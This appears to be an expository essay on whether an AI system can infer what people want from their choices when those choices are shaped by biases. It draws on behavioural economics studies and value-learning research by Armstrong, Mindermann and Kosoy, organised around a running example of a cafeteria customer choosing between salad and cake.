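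Biechy and colleagues prove that, for any error rate the observer is willing to accept, a finite number of forced failures is enough to identify the user's type from her next choice. The proof requires her to be confident enough at the start to misread nearly all of those failures. For an error rate of 10%, their formula guarantees that 260 failures are enough. In the simulations, the observer was right 95% of the time after about 16. A gentler version lets the user choose freely and makes the option fail only when she picks it. This version took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user faced only 9.6 forced failures on average, compared with 16.1 in the original version.

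The test can fail completely for a static bias. If v is 0, the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for one. She then records forced failures just as an unbiased user would, so the observer learns nothing. If v is above 0, the biased and unbiased users record different results, but Biechy and colleagues don't work out how many failures it would take to tell them apart. It might take many, since both users would probably abandon an option that seemed to fail most of the time. The gentler test failed to detect a weaker confirmation bias within 600 rounds, while the forced version detected it in about 24.

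The proof that watching is not enough applies to static bias, whereas the proof that forced failures work applies to confirmation bias. Nobody knows whether an observer could detect confirmation bias from choices alone, so forced failures may be a faster way to learn something the observer could also learn by watching for longer.

No people took part in these experiments. Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. They want any real test to be low-stakes and done with the user's consent.

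The test also assumes that the user wants successes. Someone loyal to a friend's struggling restaurant may notice every bad meal and still go back. An observer using this test would wrongly classify her as biased.

### Putting the tax on the label

Economists have tried a gentler change in a real shop. American shops usually leave sales tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested whether shoppers allow for the tax. For three weeks in early 2006, they put extra tags showing the price with tax on about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket, where the tax was 7.375%. They compared sales of these products with sales of other toiletries in the same aisle and with toiletry sales at two similar stores in nearby cities.

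Shoppers who already counted the tax would have had no reason to react to the tags. In fact, sales fell by 2.2 items a week in each product category, from a base of 29, relative to the comparison products. That is a fall of 7.6%. Judging by how sales of these products normally respond to prices, a price rise as large as the tax would have reduced them by about 11.7%. The fraction of the tax that shoppers normally take into account is therefore

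$$\theta=1-\frac{7.6}{1.59\times7.375}\approx0.35$$

where 1.59 is the percentage fall in sales for each 1% rise in price. A 10% sales tax reduces demand only as much as a 3.5% price rise would.

One store over three weeks is limited evidence. Chetty and colleagues ran 4,725 imaginary versions of the experiment on other weeks, stores and products in the same data, and about 7% of them showed at least as large a fall in sales. Shoppers may also have bought less because they disliked the 750 new tags. The researchers therefore looked at beer, which carries both an excise tax that is part of the posted price and a sales tax that is not. Using changes in state taxes between 1970 and 2003, they estimated that a 1% price increase from excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.87%, while the same increase from sales tax reduced it by 0.20%. Averaged over several versions of the analysis, and adjusted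 for the other goods that sales tax covers, people responded to the sales tax only about 6% as strongly as to the excise tax. The difference was still there after three years.

Shoppers seem to know about the tax but not think of it while they are choosing. The researchers questioned 91 customers on their way into the supermarket. Three quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly identified seven out of eight products as taxed or untaxed. Because the error is systematic, an observer who assumed that shoppers always respond to the full price could mistake it for a preference and infer that they mind paying $1 in tax less than paying $1 in price.

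To infer what shoppers want, Chetty and colleagues assume that taxes affect people's welfare only through what they end up buying, and that people choose what is best for them when they can see the full price. If so, what shoppers choose when the tag includes the tax shows what they want, and a different choice when it doesn't is a mistake. This inference would fail if shoppers also made mistakes about prices they could see, but it is plausible because hardly anyone would prefer to pay a tax just because the label omits it. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones, in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, again found underreaction on average, among 2,998 online shoppers. They also showed that the size of the error varies between people, which makes a tax more costly to society than the average error alone would imply.

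### When choices change with the framing

It is often less clear in which version of the situation people choose well. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose relying only on comparisons where a person's choices never conflict. They use the term "ancillary condition" for a feature of the situation that may affect what someone chooses but that an evaluator doesn't count as part of the outcome, such as the time of the choice or which option is the default. One option ranks above another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. They prove that this ranking contains no cycles, and that no other ranking can settle more comparisons without overruling some choice the person made.

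When choices conflict, neither option ranks above the other. If the display is an ancillary condition, Ruth's choices conflict, because she sometimes picks salad over cake and sometimes cake over salad.

Whether the display is an ancillary condition is much the same question as whether it causes a bias. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else makes the choice. A car's colour means the same to its driver whoever picked it, so colour is part of the outcome. When the assistant takes over, Ruth is no longer choosing for herself at noon, so that condition is part of the act of choosing. The display could be part of either. If the assistant picked her lunch, cake on the counter might still make the meal feel festive, but it could no longer tempt her into a bad choice.

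A more definite answer requires leaving some choices out. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those in which people misunderstand their options, as American visitors to Britain do when they look the wrong way before stepping into the road. They define a mistake as a choice made in such a situation that conflicts with what the person chooses in situations without that problem. They argue that addiction fits this definition because cues linked to a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. If so, choices made away from the cues are the better guide to what the person wants. This argument depends on evidence from neuroscience that no record of choices could replace.

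The choice a person makes most often may not show what she wants. Ruth eats salad at 800 of 1,000 lunches, but only because the staff display cake on just 200 days. If they displayed it on most days, the count could reverse. A rare situation may also be the one in which a person sees her options most clearly.

*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) starts with the people whose choices don't depend on the framing. Its data come from a large American firm that changed its pension scheme in 1998. Before the change, new employees had to sign up to join, and 49.1% did. Afterwards, the firm enrolled them unless they opted out, and 85.9% stayed in.

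Each employee faced only one of these rules, so we can't tell which individuals would have acted differently under the other. But suppose automatic enrolment only pushes people towards joining. Then the 49.1% who signed up on their own would also have stayed in under the new rule, and the 14.1% who opted out would not have signed up under the old one. These two groups, who would choose the same way under either rule, make up 63.2% of employees, and 77.7% of them (49.1/63.2) want the pension.

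The other 36.8% do whatever the default is, and the enrolment figures don't directly show what they want, so the share of all employees who want the pension could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%. Goldin and Reck narrow this range with further assumptions. If employees who follow the default are as likely to want the pension as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay, the share is about 75%. If they follow it because the choice matters little to them, a model of that behaviour gives about 69%.

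Even the figure for the consistent group depends on four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option is better for an employee.
- Employees hired before and after the change are alike in the relevant ways.
- The default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction.
- People who would choose the same thing under both rules want what they choose.

The last of these is where a bias is most likely to be mistaken for a preference. Suppose an employee would stay out of a pension plan whether or not enrollment was the default, because she always puts this month's spending ahead of her retirement. Under this method, she counts as someone who doesn't want a pension. Goldin and Reck acknowledge the problem and note that varying the bias as well as the default could help separate bias from preference. To do that, the researcher has to know which bias to vary.

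Ruth is like the employees who follow the default, because her choice changes with the display. Other customers may eat salad whether or not there is cake on the counter, which is some evidence about what they want. But using it to infer what Ruth wants means assuming that she wants the same thing and is just less able to resist cake.

### Why an experiment still needs a premise

Experiments can reveal things that past behaviour doesn't. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show that this is true even for an agent with no biases. Their agent knows exactly what its decisions lead to in a familiar setting, and always does what is best according to its own model of the world. The observer can see what the agent is trying to achieve.

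In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure varies. The observer wants to predict its choice for new patients, who take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two models of the world fit all the existing data equally well. Under one, treatment A would work for 20% of the new patients and B for 80%. Under the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI uses, and so can't predict its choice. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision, which is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old setting.

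Rawat and Rust describe a study in which economists forecast how Danes would respond to car taxes that Denmark had never had. The forecast relied on inferred preferences and on the assumption that people choose what best satisfies them. An assistant that is unsure whether Ruth chooses this way can't safely predict her response when the cake moves, so it has to move the cake and see what she does.

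However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already covers every such experiment. It assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy, which for Ruth includes what she would do if the staff hid the cake, announced it or gave it away. An experiment reveals one more part of that policy, but any goal still fits the whole policy when paired with a suitable planner.

So an experiment can narrow down what Ruth wants only if we also assume which condition shows her true preference. Assumptions that seem reasonable in other cases lead to different conclusions about her.

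| Premise | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|
| People choose best when everything relevant is in plain view, as with the tax labels | She wants cake, and overlooks it when it is in the kitchen |
| Cues can distort choices, as in addiction | She wants salad |
| Only comparisons without conflicting choices count | Neither dish ranks above the other |
| People whose choices vary want the same as people whose choices don't | It depends on the other customers |

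The top row is awkward because the premise that worked so well for cosmetics and deodorants implies that Ruth's 800 salads were the mistakes. An experiment could cast some doubt on this reading. The staff could remind her every morning that there is cake in the kitchen. If she still ate salad, forgetfulness would no longer explain it, and anyone who wanted to keep the premise would have to argue that people judge cake properly only when they can see it. Some people might argue that, and a reminder can't show that they are wrong.

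### Three changes to Ruth's lunch

The most obvious experiment is to hide the cake, but this can't distinguish the two accounts of Ruth. With the cake in the kitchen, both predict that she will choose salad, as she does on an ordinary day. Hiding the cake may well help her, but her choosing salad afterwards would not show that it had.

Announcing the cake in advance is more promising. Suppose the staff tell Ruth at nine that there will be cake on the counter at noon. If she wants salad and knows her weakness, she may bring lunch from home or ask them to leave the cake in the kitchen, as Evans and colleagues' diner took the long way to avoid the doughnut shop. Someone who enjoys cake on display days has no obvious reason to do this. But if Ruth does nothing, the assistant learns much less, because people who don't foresee their own lapses also do nothing.

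The staff could also let her decide whether to display the cake. She would then be choosing for the first time between days with cake on display and days without it. Her choice would give an assistant some evidence, which it previously lacked, about whether to have cake put out every day.

The clearest of these tests is to tell Ruth that cake will be on display tomorrow and ask her to order today. The table shows what three accounts of her behavior predict.

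| Situation | Wants salad, but gives in to cake she can see | Wants cake on display days and plans well | Wants cake on display days, but underrates it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake in the kitchen | Salad | Salad | Salad |
| Cake on display, chooses at noon | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| Cake on display, orders the day before | Salad | Cake | Salad |

If she orders cake, she probably wants it on display days, though the thought of it may have been enough to tempt her. If she orders salad, the assistant can rule out the explanation that she wants cake on display days and plans well, which her ordinary lunches could never rule out.

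It is still possible that Ruth underrates cake in advance. Bernheim and Rangel discuss this kind of reversal, in which someone picks one thing ahead of time and another in the moment. Some people trust the earlier choice because it is made away from temptation. Others trust the later one because people can't fully appreciate a pleasure until it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel write, "Choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy." Asking Ruth which choice should count doesn't resolve it by itself either, because she has to answer at a particular time, and if she answers the day before, she is again judging the cake from a distance.

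However, a simplicity prior over complete explanations now favors the account in which Ruth wants salad and gives in. The account in which she underrates cake needs both an exception in her goal and a bias in her planner. If each takes 20 bits, that account takes 40 bits and the salad account takes 20, so the salad account becomes about a million times as probable as the other. Before she ordered in advance, the two accounts tied because the bias and the exception were equally long.

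The tie returns if we suppose Ruth wants "salad unless cake was in view when I chose". By this goal, she makes no mistakes at noon or the day before, and the exception takes about as many bits to describe as the bias it replaces. But this goal is stranger than the one it amends. Cake might really taste better on a festive day, whereas this goal makes the value of the same cake, on the same counter, depend on when she ordered it.

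The assistant can exclude this possibility by assuming that goals concern what happens to a person and not the circumstances in which she chose it. Bernheim and Rangel distinguish experience from choice in roughly this way, and the assumption seems safe for most lunches. But it would lead the assistant to misread a customer who enjoys cake because she didn't plan to have it. Like Ruth, she would order salad the day before and take cake at the counter.

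## Can the person's own judgement, or the process behind the choice, break the tie?

An assistant that has run out of experiments could ask Ruth whether taking the cake was a mistake. Kosoy thinks such judgements are revealing. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she answers critics who say that behavioural economists have shown people to be irrational, and that people therefore have no utility functions. She suspects that many of those findings wouldn't replicate, but her main reply is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational. Once they learn about an error, they behave differently, unless the error is too minor to be worth correcting.

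If an error were part of what someone wanted, learning about it would give her no reason to change her behaviour. Kosoy therefore attributes irrational behaviour to limited resources, vanishing errors or noise. Anchoring fits this account well, because someone who discovers that the last two digits of her social security number raised her offer for a keyboard is unlikely to insist that those digits make keyboards more valuable to her.

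An assistant could turn the argument into a rule that if someone understands a habit, calls it a mistake and drops it, the habit should be attributed to her planner. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth her lunch record, and from then on she asks the staff to keep the cake in the kitchen. A rival goal could account for this by adding "until somebody showed me the record", but that makes the goal longer, while wanting salad already gives her an obvious reason to ask. The rule is still a normative assumption, though, and the assistant may have talked her into wanting something new.

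The rule also misses some of the people who most need help. Evans and colleagues describe a smoker who regrets every cigarette but keeps smoking. Under the rule, he counts as wanting to smoke because he doesn't change. To call his smoking a mistake, an assistant has to trust what he says over what he does, even after he has had years to think about it.

### Do people agree about what counts as a mistake?

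At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais gave Leonard Savage a problem about gambles. Savage's theory of rational choice includes the "sure-thing principle", under which people should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they pick. The table shows a version of the problem discussed in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), with each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

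| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. This breaks the principle, because tickets 12–100 make no difference to either choice, and the other 11 tickets offer the same choice both times. No utility function for money can fit both preferences. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $500,000 be worth x and $2,500,000 be worth 1. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires x > 0.1 + 0.89x, so x must be above about 0.909. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.1 > 0.11x, so x must be below that same value.

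These people may be making an error, or they may care about more than money and would hate to end up with nothing after turning down a certain fortune. A utility function that included this feeling could fit both choices. Savage broke the principle when Allais gave him the problem. After thinking it over, he concluded that he had made an error, which is the reaction Kosoy describes.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage had. They gave 29 people a version of the problem with imaginary money. Those who broke the principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

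Twenty-nine people making imaginary choices is weak evidence, but a later repeat with 147 people and real money had a similar result. The 60 people who broke the principle at first then read an argument for it, and 32 of them came round to it. The other 87 read Allais's argument against it, and 33 of them gave it up, so 61 people broke the principle after reading. If an assistant treated each person's choice after reflection as their real preference, its conclusions would depend on which argument it had shown them. People who read both arguments might agree more, but nobody in this experiment read both.

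Kosoy's account does better in an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, who asked people which general rules they wanted their choices to follow. About 83% chose the sure-thing principle, and three quarters of those people then broke it. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% dropped the rule. So people were about twice as likely to side with the rule as with their choices, though half changed neither.

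Even when someone corrects herself, we may learn little about anyone else from the correction. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines how Savage persuaded himself that he had erred. They defend his reasoning against a philosophical objection to the idea that people can reason their way to consistency, but they don't think it supports economists who claim to identify the hidden preferences of people who break the rules. Savage already accepted the principle he had violated, and someone who doesn't accept it has nothing to correct.

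Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's study, among others, as evidence that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig found that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. People also fail to notice some of their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's assessment of her own rationality, because a different past or a different way of asking would have changed it.

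This evidence is strongest for hard cases. Miller compared explanations of behaviour, but different explanations can lead to the same verdict on whether the behaviour was a mistake, and the Allais problem is famous because thoughtful people disagree about it. In the blog post *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong himself points out that people often agree that somebody is angry, or that being drunk makes people less rational. He calls the problem of learning values "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and suggests that a machine could learn the assumptions people already use to interpret each other. A reader objected that those assumptions also lead people to misjudge each other, so the machine would need a way to detect when the assumptions are unreliable.

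### Looking at how someone reached a choice

Suppose the assistant could examine what happens in Ruth's head as she reaches for the cake. Armstrong's post *Poker example* introduces a poker game between Alice and Bob to illustrate what this might add. Alice has a full house, kings and tens. Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice must call or fold, and then the hand ends.

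She may want to win money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot of it. These goals are exact opposites for this hand. Her actions also depend on how she judges her chances of winning.

| How Alice judges her chances | What she expects | If she wants the money | If she wants Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the cards | To win | Calls | Folds |
| By Bob's confidence | To lose | Folds | Calls |

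Alice calls, which fits two of the four combinations. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each of those two. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who can read Alice's program can see which goal she has.

One could also find out whether Alice wants money or Bob by watching her play a hand in which she has glimpsed Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that anyone who interprets people this way is already making many normative assumptions. Without those assumptions, Alice could want Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, though she would then not be much like a human being. Reading the program avoids the theorem that any goal fits any behaviour, because two programs can behave identically in every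 situation and still work differently inside.

The reader must still work out what the program's parts mean, because the same program can fit opposite goals. Suppose the names are missing, and the program calculates a number x that falls as Bob looks more confident, then calls if x is below one half. If x is Alice's chance of winning, she is calling in order to lose. But if she thinks Bob looks confident only when he is bluffing, x could be her chance of losing, in which case she is calling in order to win.

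Armstrong suggests evidence that would help in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*. If x estimates Alice's chance of winning, it should move the right way after Bob shows his cards and be higher when her own cards are better. When part of a program tracks something in the world, there is good reason to think it represents that thing.

A bad enough mistake can undermine this test. Armstrong's example comes from Codenames, a game in which Bob gives a one-word clue and Alice has to guess which word he means. Bob says "aquatic", meaning "dolphin". Alice's program picks the word closest to the clue on its map of Bob's associations, which is "New York", and every correction makes the map less accurate. Alice may be trying to win with a terrible model of Bob, or the map may be a list of what Bob *doesn't* mean, in which case she is losing on purpose. The map alone fits either account, so the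 evidence that she has made a mistake comes from the rest of her program. Armstrong would favour the bad model if the map belonged to a larger part of the program that she used whenever she saw Bob or thought about him.

### Putting labels on the parts

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes black-box, white-box and structured white-box knowledge of an agent. An observer with black-box knowledge knows the agent's policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, and structured white-box knowledge adds labels for the algorithm's parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

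Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and Armstrong thinks a preference for simplicity works well for choosing among them. But it works badly for deciding which parts of an algorithm to label "beliefs" and which to label "preferences". If two parts feed into a third in the same way, we can swap their labels without making the description longer. We can also expand the "action selector" to include nearly the whole agent. This shortens the description, because we no longer have to specify where one part stops and the next begins, but it brings back the degenerate explanation in which Ruth wants nothing.

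To rule out such labellings, Armstrong adds what he calls structural assumptions. For instance, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and sudden changes in preferences should tend to accompany personal crises. Somebody has to supply these assumptions, because even full observation of the agent reveals only the unlabelled algorithm. Armstrong hopes a few will be enough for a machine to sort a brain into sensible parts, but he allows that beliefs, preferences and biases may be too tangled for even a long list to separate.

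The assumption about slow change would exclude many silly labellings, but it would help little with Ruth, because a weakness for cake can last as long as a taste for salad. A brain scan might do better. Suppose it showed one process ranking the dishes, with salad on top, and another that started at the sight of cake and moved her hand before the ranking had any effect. We would naturally call the second process a bias. Suppose instead that the sight of cake changed the ranking itself. She might really want cake more at that moment, or the display might be distorting her forecast of how much she would enjoy it, as Bernheim and Rangel believe happens in addiction. The scan would show which process the display affects, but we would still have to decide whether everything that affects the ranking counts as a preference.

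One reader asked Armstrong what happens if no part of the algorithm corresponds to preferences, and they are just a way for onlookers to interpret it. Armstrong agreed that they are an interpretation, but thought some interpretations might still be clearer or more useful than others. Another reader gave the example of hockey teams switching ends at the start of the second period. Someone who knows that each team wants to score can give a much shorter description of how play changes. That is a good reason to attribute goals to hockey teams, but we still couldn't tell whether a team that always shoots from too far out is making a mistake or likes long shots.

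Kosoy also wants to use more than outward behaviour. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said her approach treats a person as a computation that the universe is running, so it automatically includes the person's thoughts. She also models people as learners who may learn imperfectly. Including thoughts could give an assistant far more evidence about Ruth, such as whether she was thinking about salad as she took the cake, but that evidence would need the same kind of interpretation.

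### Building a utility function from small preferences

Armstrong himself proposes looking for something smaller than a complete goal. People often imagine a situation, real or hypothetical, and judge some outcome in it to be better or worse. He calls the imagined situation and the judgement together a proto-preference, or in other posts a partial preference. "I'd feel better this afternoon if I had the salad" would be one of Ruth's. Armstrong chooses to build his account of what a person wants from these proto-preferences, and that choice is a normative assumption too.

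The marks conflict and leave a lot out, so they need combining. Armstrong's first method turned each partial preference into a utility function that ignored everything the preference didn't mention, then added these functions together, giving stronger preferences more weight. In *Toy model piece 5*, he explains why this fails. Suppose Ruth has only judged that salad is better than cake, and that cake is better than soup and better than a sandwich. If each comparison adds 1 point to the better dish and subtracts 1 from the worse, salad gets 1 point. Cake loses 1 and gains 2, so it also gets 1 point. The method rates them equally, even though Ruth judged salad to be better.

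*Full toy model for preference learning* takes a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences and turns them into a single utility function. The method includes "meta-preferences", which are preferences about one's own preferences, and uses them to raise or lower the weights of those preferences. Ruth's own judgement can therefore affect the result. Suppose her preference for salad has a weight of 3, and her preference for cake when she sees it has a weight of 5. If she wishes she cared less about cake, and this halves the weight to 2.5, salad wins. If the wish only reduces the weight by a quarter, to 3.75, cake still wins. So how much the designers let a meta-preference count can determine whether the assistant treats the cake as a lapse.

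A reader of *Figuring out what Alice wants* questioned whether anyone could find these marks in a brain. When Ruth imagines what a friend would like for lunch, her brain contains marks that belong to her model of the friend, and an observer must not mistake them for her own. The reader predicted that most neuroscientists would say they couldn't do this within ten years, but still called the approach the most promising one for learning values. Armstrong conceded that, for now, his hopes for neuroscience were closer to science fiction.

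### Perhaps there is no rational agent inside

Armstrong says in the same exchange that human values "don't exist in the world" in a form that a machine could simply learn. Infante and colleagues raise a similar doubt about "preference purification", a method in economics that treats a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what she would have chosen without them. They argue that the method pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, biases belong to the shell and the agent inside has the real preferences, but economists who use the method don't describe the agent's psychology or explain where its rationality comes from.

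Noticing an error may not be enough to correct it. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. Since every student could leave with either a mug or money, it is hard to see a good reason for the gap. But the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so a student who learned about the experiment still wouldn't know.

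In another experiment, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick a snack such as a Mars bar than those who chose after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day. So what Ruth orders ahead can also depend on how hungry she is when she orders, even though ordering ahead seemed to be the clearest test of what she wants.

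Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges", discuss a cafeteria much like Ruth's, where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. They describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't make if they had complete self-control, among other things. For Ruth, this assumes the answer, because complete self-control would lead her to salad only if the part of her that wants salad ought to be in control.

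Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When suppliers sell identical electricity at different prices, customers who choose a higher price are making a mistake, because everyone can rank the options by price. Salad and cake can't be ranked this way. They add that someone can act against her own interests without making a mistake in this sense. A two-year-old who wants more chocolate will enjoy it, and a parent who takes it away to balance the child's diet isn't correcting the child's reasoning. An assistant might likewise have good reason to hide Ruth's cake even if she wants it, but it shouldn't then claim to be giving her what she wants.

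Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman's defence of preference purification, and he published a reply. He questioned their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that economists have little evidence about them. He also questioned their view that policy should help people to choose instead of trying to satisfy purified preferences. In their response, *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledged that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

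*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist using structural rationality can ask which preferences would make a person coherent without assuming a perfect reasoner inside her. This does seem to remove the inner agent. But a student could become coherent by valuing the mug at $3.12, $5 or $7.12 both times, so the economist still needs a reason to pick one.

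*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the available reasons by the principle each relies on. Under "normative context-independence", what is good for Ruth can't depend on features such as the display, so she must have one ranking of salad and cake for every day. Under "consumer sovereignty", her own choices decide what is good for her, even if they change with the display. The two principles conflict over her lunches, and we can't tell from what she chose which principle to give up.

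Kosoy answers such doubts by arguing that calling an AI "good" or "safe" already presupposes people with values. Asking which AI we *should* build also presupposes that we can choose according to our values. She would extend the theory to people with several selves only after the simpler version was well understood and had clearly failed. She doesn't expect philosophical argument alone to settle the matter, and would check the developed theory's implications against intuition and cognitive science.

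This is a good reply to someone who thinks people have no values at all. It is less effective against Infante and colleagues, because a student can have clear values about her health, her friends and her savings and still have no exact price for a mug. Ruth may care about being healthy and about enjoying lunch without having a settled view on how to trade them off when there is cake in front of her. If so, an assistant would be inventing a preference whether it concluded that she wants the cake or that she wants salad and suffers from a bias.

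### Tendencies that people stand by

Loss aversion, a tendency to mind losses more than equal gains, is one explanation for the mug prices. Chan and colleagues counted it as a bias in their simulations, and for some people it is one. An owner who refuses $5 for her mug because she expects to miss it has made a bad forecast if she then sells it by accident and never thinks of it again. But if she does miss it, her price reflects something that matters to her, and she may see nothing wrong with being attached to her own things. Another owner might miss his mug just as much and wish he didn't. It might then be right to respect her refusal to sell but give him a little help in overcoming his.

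Partiality is even harder to classify. Suppose a mother spends £1,000 on a holiday for her son when the money would do far more for a stranger. An observer who assumes that she values everyone's welfare equally would see a systematic bias towards her son. Most parents would reject this description, and learning about it wouldn't change what they did, so by Kosoy's test they want what they choose. But if the same mother interviewed people for a job and discovered that she favoured applicants who reminded her of her son, she would probably call that a mistake. An assistant therefore has to judge case by case whether partiality is a goal or a mistake.

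She might also have no firm opinion about some cases in between, such as finding her son a summer job through a friend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that a utility function ignores the possibility that some values have no common measure. If loyalty and fairness have none, the mother may have no exact weighting of the two for a bias to distort. Kosoy's scoring rule would still divide all its probability among candidate utility functions, leaving none for the possibility that she doesn't have one.
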